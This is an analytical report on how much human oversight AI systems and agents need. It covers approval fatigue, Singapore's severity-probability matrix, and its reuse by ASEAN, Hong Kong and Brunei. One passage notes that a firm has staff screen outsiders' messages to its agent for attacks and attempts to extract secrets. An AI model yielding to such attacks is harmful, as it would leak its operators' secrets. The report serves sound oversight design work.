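The lender could have a person approve all 500 actions. At a minute each, this would take more than eight hours a week, and the approver would see one harmful action in every thousand. If the approver caught 60% of the harmful actions, the weekly chance of harm would fall from 39% to 18%. If boredom reduced the catch rate to 10%, the chance of harm would fall only to 36%. Both catch rates are invented, but the experiments on automation bias make such a decline plausible.

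IMDA similarly considers continuous oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. It warns that requiring such oversight can cause automation bias and alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to frequent requests. It doesn't suggest how many requests one person can handle.

In the table above, a person approves only 26 actions a week and can spend several minutes on each. This does little to reduce the total number of errors. Even if the person caught every error in those 26, there would still be a 38% chance each week of a harmful error among the other 474. The benefit is in preventing the worst errors. If the person catches 60% of errors, the chance that at least one of the 26 gravest actions goes wrong falls from 2.6% to about 1%. The lender has to make the remaining errors tolerable by limiting what the agent can open, spend and change.

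Approving actions one at a time can also miss a pattern. Ten payments of S$900 to the same supplier are each below the limit but total S$9,000. A weekly cap on small payments would catch this. In a testing guide released in October, IMDA similarly stresses examining an agent's actions throughout a task, not just the final output, AsiaOne reported.

To detect fatigue, IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and looking for approvers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. Override rates are even harder to interpret here than for loans. If 0.1% of an agent's actions are wrong, someone who reviews 26 actions a week and makes no mistakes would reject only one or two a year.

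### Disagreement over where to slow an agent down

The companies in IMDA's published case studies put the human check at different points. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain software, has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent, to filter out attacks and attempts to extract secrets. The company expects to drop this check as the agent improves.

Others have a person approve the plan. At the payments company Ant International, users confirm a written workflow before software turns it into code. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, has its human resources director set limits for each month's payroll, including which records the agent may use and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. One careful approval can cover hundreds of actions, which avoids most of the fatigue, but a wrong salary that fits within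 the limits would still go through.

Dayos, an automation company, comes closest to using the matrix. It scored each type of IT support request by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step, but not by probability. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, subject to audits every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. None of the matrix's three levels bars an AI system from a task in this way.

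Dayos treats everything in its first group, including password resets, as fully reversible, which seems optimistic. If an impostor requests the reset, the company can change the password again but can't recover any data the impostor has copied. The agent asks the person who made the request to confirm its solution, but an impostor would confirm it.

The sharpest disagreement is over how long an approval should last. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval. By default, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command (a direct instruction to the computer) is permanent for that project or command. This reduces interruptions, but often gives the more powerful tool the longer permission. To compensate, CodeBuddy asks again when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already allowed it, so the arrangement depends on the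 software detecting the danger.

In November, Singapore's IMDA, Cyber Security Agency and GovTech (the government's technology agency) advised consumers to choose one-time approval over options such as "always allow", according to AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026). But GovTech lets its own developers use sandboxes, closed environments in which a coding agent can run some commands without constantly asking for approval. This is partly to reduce the mental load on approvers.

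GovTech's two positions are compatible, because a mistake in a sandbox does limited damage, while a consumer's agent works in real accounts. A consumer who approves three purchases a week is also unlikely to tire of doing so. This suggests that an agent should pause for approval before it takes an action outside the space where mistakes are easy to fix. The lender's agent would therefore pause before sending or paying.

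ASD is more cautious. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out paying bills. It also advises having a person review, approve and monitor the agents' actions, particularly where other users or outside services may be involved.

Some governments classify whole systems or tasks instead. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from a group of UK regulators called the DRCF, sets out five levels of autonomy, from "tool" to "autonomous actor". The law firm Ashurst expects classifying systems on this scale to become a basic step in governance. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of scheduling a meeting to explain its levels. At the first level the software suggests times, at the second it drafts an invitation for approval, and at the third it schedules the meeting itself under delegated permissions.

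Canada's example is clear because it involves only one task. But the lender's agent would be at the second level when it writes to a new supplier and at the third when it pays a small invoice. A single label is more useful for deciding how closely to examine an agent before launch. The pharmaceutical company MSD uses its five levels of agency this way, according to IMDA. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, while those at the highest levels also need software that enforces the company's rules as they run.

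## Reuse in ASEAN and other Asian guidance

In February 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten members, issued the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. The Guide is voluntary, like the Model Framework, and covers what ASEAN calls traditional AI, such as systems that predict, filter or recommend. ASEAN wrote it mainly for organisations but also encourages governments to consult it when making policy. The Guide includes Singapore's matrix, and ASEAN's additions resolve some questions the PDPC left open but create a few new problems.

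### What ASEAN kept and what it changed

ASEAN reused most of Singapore's section on human involvement, including its title. The grid has the same four cells, still without a level of involvement assigned to any of them, and the three levels have the same names. ASEAN also repeated the considerations in the PDPC's 2020 footnote almost word for word (the nature of the harm, its reversibility and whether a human can usefully take part), but moved them to the main text. ASEAN's introduction cites the second edition of the Model Framework as an example of existing guidance, but there is no citation beside the matrix.

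The PDPC's axes measure harm to the person or organisation that a decision is about, while ASEAN's measure harm to a slightly different group, "users and individuals involved in the AI system lifecycle". ASEAN defines a user as anyone who interacts with the system and can feel the effects of its decisions. A loan applicant counts under both versions, but if DBS's filter wrongly dismisses an alert about a money launderer, the launderer's victims don't clearly count under either.

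ASEAN gives more attention than the PDPC to widespread harms. It prompts organisations to ask how many people the system affects or could affect, so two lenders with the same error rate but different loan volumes would give different answers. But the number of people isn't an axis of the matrix, and ASEAN doesn't explain how it should change the result. ASEAN also suggests considering people's livelihoods, their privacy and the integrity of markets when assessing severity or probability. The assessment can therefore include the herding that a popular stock-picking algorithm can cause, which the PDPC's definition left out.

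Reversibility appears twice, as a consideration in computing severity or probability and as a separate factor. An organisation following both instructions could rate a permanent harm as more severe and then add more human involvement for the same reason. It would do better to count reversibility once, as part of severity.

ASEAN's descriptions of the three levels of oversight are mostly better than Singapore's. For human-over-the-loop, ASEAN replaced the GPS example with a car in "full self-driving" mode, whose driver really is supervising because they have to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. For human-in-the-loop, ASEAN says the reviewer should take the time to assess each recommendation and not accept it for the sake of efficiency. It also warns of automation bias, which it calls "rubber stamping", but doesn't suggest how to detect it.

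ASEAN also asks how much the AI's output matters to the person deciding, since it may be the only input or one of many. HSBC's loan staff, who use the AI's score as one of several inputs, have more information than a reviewer who sees only "refuse". Whatever the level of human involvement, ASEAN wants organisations to record how the system and its users behave. The lender would need to do this anyway to measure its reviewers' catch rate.

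ASEAN asks organisations to assess every type of user and give special consideration to vulnerable and marginalised people. The PDPC's prompt about vulnerable people is in a different section from the matrix, and moving it next to the matrix could change a result. For example, the lender's AI wrongly refuses 6% of self-employed applicants and 1% of everyone else. If the line between low and high probability is 1.5%, the probability of harm is high for self-employed applicants and low for everyone else.

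ASEAN emphasises differences between countries more than the PDPC does, and notes that a product acceptable in one country may be offensive in another. A food shop that recommends pork to Muslim customers could cause real offence, so the PDPC's low severity rating for a poor food recommendation may not hold everywhere.

### Three risk tiers for four cells

ASEAN's biggest addition is a set of three risk tiers. Minimal-risk systems, which have a low severity and a low probability of harm, may run autonomously with minimal human intervention. Medium-risk systems need a person in full or supervisory control, depending on the system and the industry. High-risk systems, defined as those with "high severity of harm and/or high probability of harm", need careful evaluation and a high degree of human control.

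The "and/or" causes a problem. Read literally, it puts three of the four cells in the top tier and leaves none for the middle one:

| Cell | Tier if "and/or" is literal | Tier if ASEAN meant "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Low severity, low probability | Minimal | Minimal |
| Low severity, high probability | High | Medium |
| High severity, low probability | High | Medium |
| High severity, high probability | High | High |

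The literal version also breaks Cox's weakest rule, because top-tier cells share edges with the bottom-tier cell. With both cuts at 0.5, a risk with probability 0.51 and severity 0.01 would be rated high, while one with 0.49 for both would be rated minimal, even though its expected harm is about 47 times as large. The "and" version satisfies the rule.

ASEAN may have meant "and", because a few paragraphs later it recommends human-in-the-loop "in general" for systems whose severity and probability of harm are both high. It had little reason to single out that cell if it wanted the same treatment for all three cells. But the recommendation could also mean that this cell needs the strictest control within the top tier.

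A lawyer's summary of the Guide in *AI Laws and Guidelines Around the World* (Tomofuji, 2026) describes likelihood and impact as each being low, medium or high. On a three-by-three grid, the tier definitions, read literally, would give one minimal cell, three medium cells and five high ones. This would account for all three tiers, but ASEAN's own drawing has only two values on each axis.

#### The food shop under ASEAN's tiers

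In Singapore's example, a food shop can leave humans out of the loop no matter how often its recommendations are poor. ASEAN's tiers give a similar answer only when poor recommendations are rare. If they are common, the shop is high-risk under the literal reading and needs close human control, while under the "and" reading it is medium-risk and still needs at least a human supervisor.

The customer in the sugary drinks example accepts one recommendation in ten, so if the shop counts the other nine as poor, the probability of harm is 90%. ASEAN's own example of human-out-of-the-loop is an algorithm that pushes products to users without a human screening its choices, but many such algorithms would fail ASEAN's test for minimal risk.

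ASEAN says that the threshold for severity should be lower in healthcare than in online shopping. This doesn't help the shop, because the severity of its harm is already low and the probability moves it up a tier. The shop could instead define harm more narrowly, for example as recommending a product containing something the customer is allergic to. That harm should be much rarer, but it is also more severe, so the shop would need to assess it separately.

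#### Rare but grave harms

ASEAN's tiers are more useful for harms that are severe but unlikely, a case for which Singapore gave no answer. Such a harm makes a system high-risk under one reading and medium-risk under the other, and both tiers involve human control. Under ASEAN's guidance, therefore, low probability alone doesn't justify leaving humans out.

The lender's common S$500 losses and rare S$20,500 losses fall in different mixed cells, but under the literal reading both make the system high-risk. That label is reasonable for a lending system, but the lender can't use it to decide which of its 10,000 applications a person should read.

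### The risk assessment template

ASEAN states that it adapted its template for a risk impact assessment, in Annex A, from Singapore's self-assessment guide, ISAGO. Four questions cover human involvement:

| Question | What ASEAN suggests considering |
|---|---|
| What are the probability and severity of harm? | Listing everyone affected, inside and outside the organisation; assessing technical and data protection risks |
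| What level of human involvement is appropriate? | The three levels, the severity and probability of risks, and other relevant factors |
| How will the organisation find, review and reduce risks after deployment? | A review period for retraining; performance indicators that alert staff; plans for when risk management fails |
| In a safety-critical system, how can staff take control, or the system safely disengage? | A controlled shutdown or return to a safe state; sending uncertain cases to a person |

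The suggestions come largely from ISAGO, but ASEAN improved the first two questions, which need only a yes or no in ISAGO. ASEAN asks the organisation to describe the harm and to state its probability, its severity and the level of human involvement.

The template also changes whose harm counts. Its first question covers users "or developers and deployers", so the lender could include its own losses from bad loans. The Guide's main text doesn't mention such losses when it defines the axes. The lender should list its losses separately from harm to applicants, or it could present a measure that protects its profits as one that protects applicants.

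The four questions don't require an organisation to give a cell, a tier, the number of people affected or the effect on vulnerable groups, although ASEAN raises all of these in the main text. An organisation could complete this part of the template without showing how its estimate of harm led to its choice of oversight. Adding lines for the cell and the reason would fix most of this.

### ASEAN's illustrations

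ASEAN illustrates this part of the Guide with three organisations, and none of them places its system on the two axes.

EY, the professional services firm, rates each of its AI models as high, medium or low risk based on the model's design, data, privacy, performance, legal compliance and several other areas. It then arranges "appropriate" monitoring and human oversight for each tier. The account of EY's method doesn't include an example of a model, the oversight that each tier gets or how EY combines the areas into one rating, so another company couldn't copy the method from it.

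Singapore's National AI Office advises public agencies that build products with large language models, according to the government's Smart Nation Group. The office considers tools for productivity and language tasks lower-risk than tools that retrieve facts, and products for internal use lower-risk than products for the public. These two distinctions could form a two-by-two grid, with task and audience as rough proxies for the probability of an error and the severity of its consequences, but the office doesn't present them that way.

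For public products, the office therefore suggests tests against hostile prompts, rewards for people who find flaws, and limits on how many queries a user can send. These recommendations don't set a level of human involvement either. Separately, teams need approval from a central workgroup before they test a product with outside users and again before they launch it, but this requirement doesn't specify who checks the product's individual answers. The example is also an odd choice for a guide to traditional AI.

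The third illustration, from Singapore's Ministry of Education, comes closest to one of the three levels, human-over-the-loop, though it doesn't use the term. The ministry is developing a system that recommends lessons and practice questions to each student. Students can follow the recommendations at their own pace, while teachers watch their progress on a dashboard, step in when necessary and add topics of their own. This level of oversight suits the potential harm, since one badly chosen exercise does little damage and a teacher can notice over several weeks that a student is falling behind.

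### Generative AI and the 2025 guide

In 2025 ASEAN added an *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*. It is written for policymakers and groups its recommendations into nine areas, including accountability, data, testing, security and incident reporting. No area is devoted to choosing a level of human involvement, and the recommendations include neither the matrix nor the three levels.

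ASEAN kept the matrix, though. It says the definitions and practices of the 2024 Guide still apply unless the new guide specifies otherwise. An organisation that wants to use a chatbot therefore has the matrix's four cells but no advice on applying them to text. It would have to decide, for example, whether to rate a single wrong answer or a whole conversation.

The expanded guide keeps the general idea that riskier systems need stronger safeguards. ASEAN notes that developers usually apply more guardrails to riskier applications, and lists human moderation as one option alongside filters on a model's inputs and outputs. It also suggests requiring more reporting for more severe incidents.

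### Hong Kong's single scale

Outside ASEAN, Hong Kong takes a similar approach without the matrix. The city's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD, not to be confused with Singapore's PDPC), published *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a model framework for organisations that buy AI systems and use them with personal data.

The regulator asks organisations to consider the probability, severity and duration of an AI system's effects on people. It then places three levels of human oversight on a single scale from lower to higher risk. Human-out-of-the-loop is for minimal or low risk, and human-in-the-loop is for high risk. The middle level is "human-in-command", in which people oversee the system and intervene whenever necessary, and it is close to Singapore's human-over-the-loop.

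A single line avoids the problem of empty tiers, but it needs a rule for weighing severity against probability, just as the PDPC's 2020 primer did. Hong Kong's regulator gives more weight to severity. It generally counts a system as high-risk if its output may significantly affect people's rights, job prospects or access to services. Its examples of higher-risk uses include assessing job applicants, analysing medical images and making automated credit decisions. The lender would therefore start at human-in-the-loop, whether its error rate was 2% or 0.2%.

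It might not stay at that level of oversight, because the regulator also allows human-in-command when human-in-the-loop isn't "cost-effective or practicable". The regulator doesn't say whether this exception applies to high-risk systems, or whose costs and benefits count. A lender that counted only its own costs could call a worthwhile review not cost-effective and move to a lower level.

Hong Kong's method is circular in the same way as Singapore's. The assessment is supposed to determine how much human oversight a system needs, but in making it the regulator already considers whether existing safeguards are adequate and treats a fully autonomous system as potentially riskier than one that only makes recommendations.

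The framework goes further than Singapore's in other respects. The regulator tells organisations to list uses of AI that are too risky to allow. It says remaining risks are acceptable only when the organisation has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable and the benefits significantly outweigh them. To keep oversight from being "merely a gesture", it wants reviewers to have training in spotting the AI's errors and biases, and the authority to veto its recommendations. It adds that an organisation may reasonably prefer a more explainable model to a more accurate one if a reviewer has to explain the decision to a customer.

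The Model Framework probably influenced Hong Kong's version, but the evidence is indirect. Hong Kong's regulator lists Singapore's second edition in an appendix with more than 30 other publications, and the two frameworks divide their advice into four similar parts. But Hong Kong's section on human oversight doesn't cite Singapore and uses a different name for the middle level.

### Brunei and its neighbours

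Brunei's AI guidance explicitly draws on Singapore's. In June 2024, *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024) listed Brunei and Laos as the two ASEAN members that neither had an AI governance policy nor discussed one in related plans. The next month, Brunei's Authority for Infocommunications Technology Industry (AITI) published its *Draft Guide on AI Governance Ethics for Public Consultation* (2024). The draft defines human-in-the-loop as active human oversight and takes several other definitions from the ASEAN Guide.

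AITI's later *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics for Brunei Darussalam* cites the second edition of Singapore's Model Framework for its definition of human-over-the-loop. An OECD summary confirms that the guide uses all three levels. AITI said the guide's principles align with the ASEAN Guide, according to The Star's *Brunei develops guideline for AI governance, ethics* (2025). A second edition of the Brunei guide followed a consultation in November 2025 and covers the risks of generative AI, according to The Star's *Brunei ramps up efforts to ensure ethical AI practices* (2026). The guide's citation of Singapore's framework concerns the levels and doesn't establish that Brunei also adopted the matrix.

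It is less clear whether other countries in the region use the matrix. *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, a Cambridge policy brief by Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reviews national policies available by March 2025. It describes a three-level model of human involvement in Singapore and Brunei, but links the levels to probability and severity only for Singapore.

The provisions reported for other countries are more general. Thailand reinforces human authority over deployment decisions, Malaysia has organisations evaluate AI risks, and Indonesia promotes risk assessments. The Philippines refers to human rights, and Vietnam's policies didn't require risk assessments at the time. A shared concern about risk isn't evidence that these countries borrowed Singapore's matrix, but the summaries are too short to rule out that some of their policies use its levels of oversight or its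 axes.

### Assessments and evidence of use

Outside commentators on the ASEAN Guide tend to approve of human involvement in principle but worry about putting it into practice. Fong, an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, praises the Guide for keeping a "human touch" and for encouraging designs that let people take over when an AI causes harm. But she warns that its safeguards will cost money, with small firms hit hardest, citing data protection research in which the smallest firms had the highest compliance costs per head. The specialists firms would need are also scarce.

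Fong suggests classifying risks by relative harm, as Thailand and the EU do, so that firms can phase in the safeguards. The Guide's existing tiers could serve this purpose, but only if they distinguish between systems. Under the literal reading, a small shop with frequent but trivial errors falls in the same tier as a hospital with a dangerous diagnostic tool, so phasing in the safeguards by tier wouldn't help the shop. Fong also suggests classifying systems by industry or by the amount of sensitive data they collect, which would avoid this problem.

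Tomofuji points out that ASEAN, unlike the EU, doesn't specify which systems are high-risk or ban any outright. *ASEAN Publishes Multipurpose AI Governance Guide* (2024), a short note from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in the National Law Review, is more positive. It calls the Guide user-friendly and describes guidance without regulation as a healthy balance for such a varied region.

Roupakia and colleagues think the region needs firmer rules. They note that the effect of ASEAN's voluntary guidance depends on how governments use it, and that most national policies lack ways to override, repair or retire a harmful system. They recommend requiring human-in-the-loop safeguards for consequential AI in the public sector, overseen by independent bodies with enforcement powers. Under such a rule, an agency couldn't avoid human approval by rating the probability of harm as low.

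There is less evidence about whether organisations use ASEAN's version of the matrix. Tomofuji writes that advisers increasingly recommend the Guide to organisations in the region, but gives no example of one that has followed it. The case studies in the Guide can't show its effect, because they describe practices that organisations already had. EY's statement that its principles align with ASEAN's isn't evidence that it changed its oversight because of them. UCARE.AI, the company that predicts hospital bills, credits Singapore's Model Framework for its practices, and its entry doesn't name a level of human involvement.
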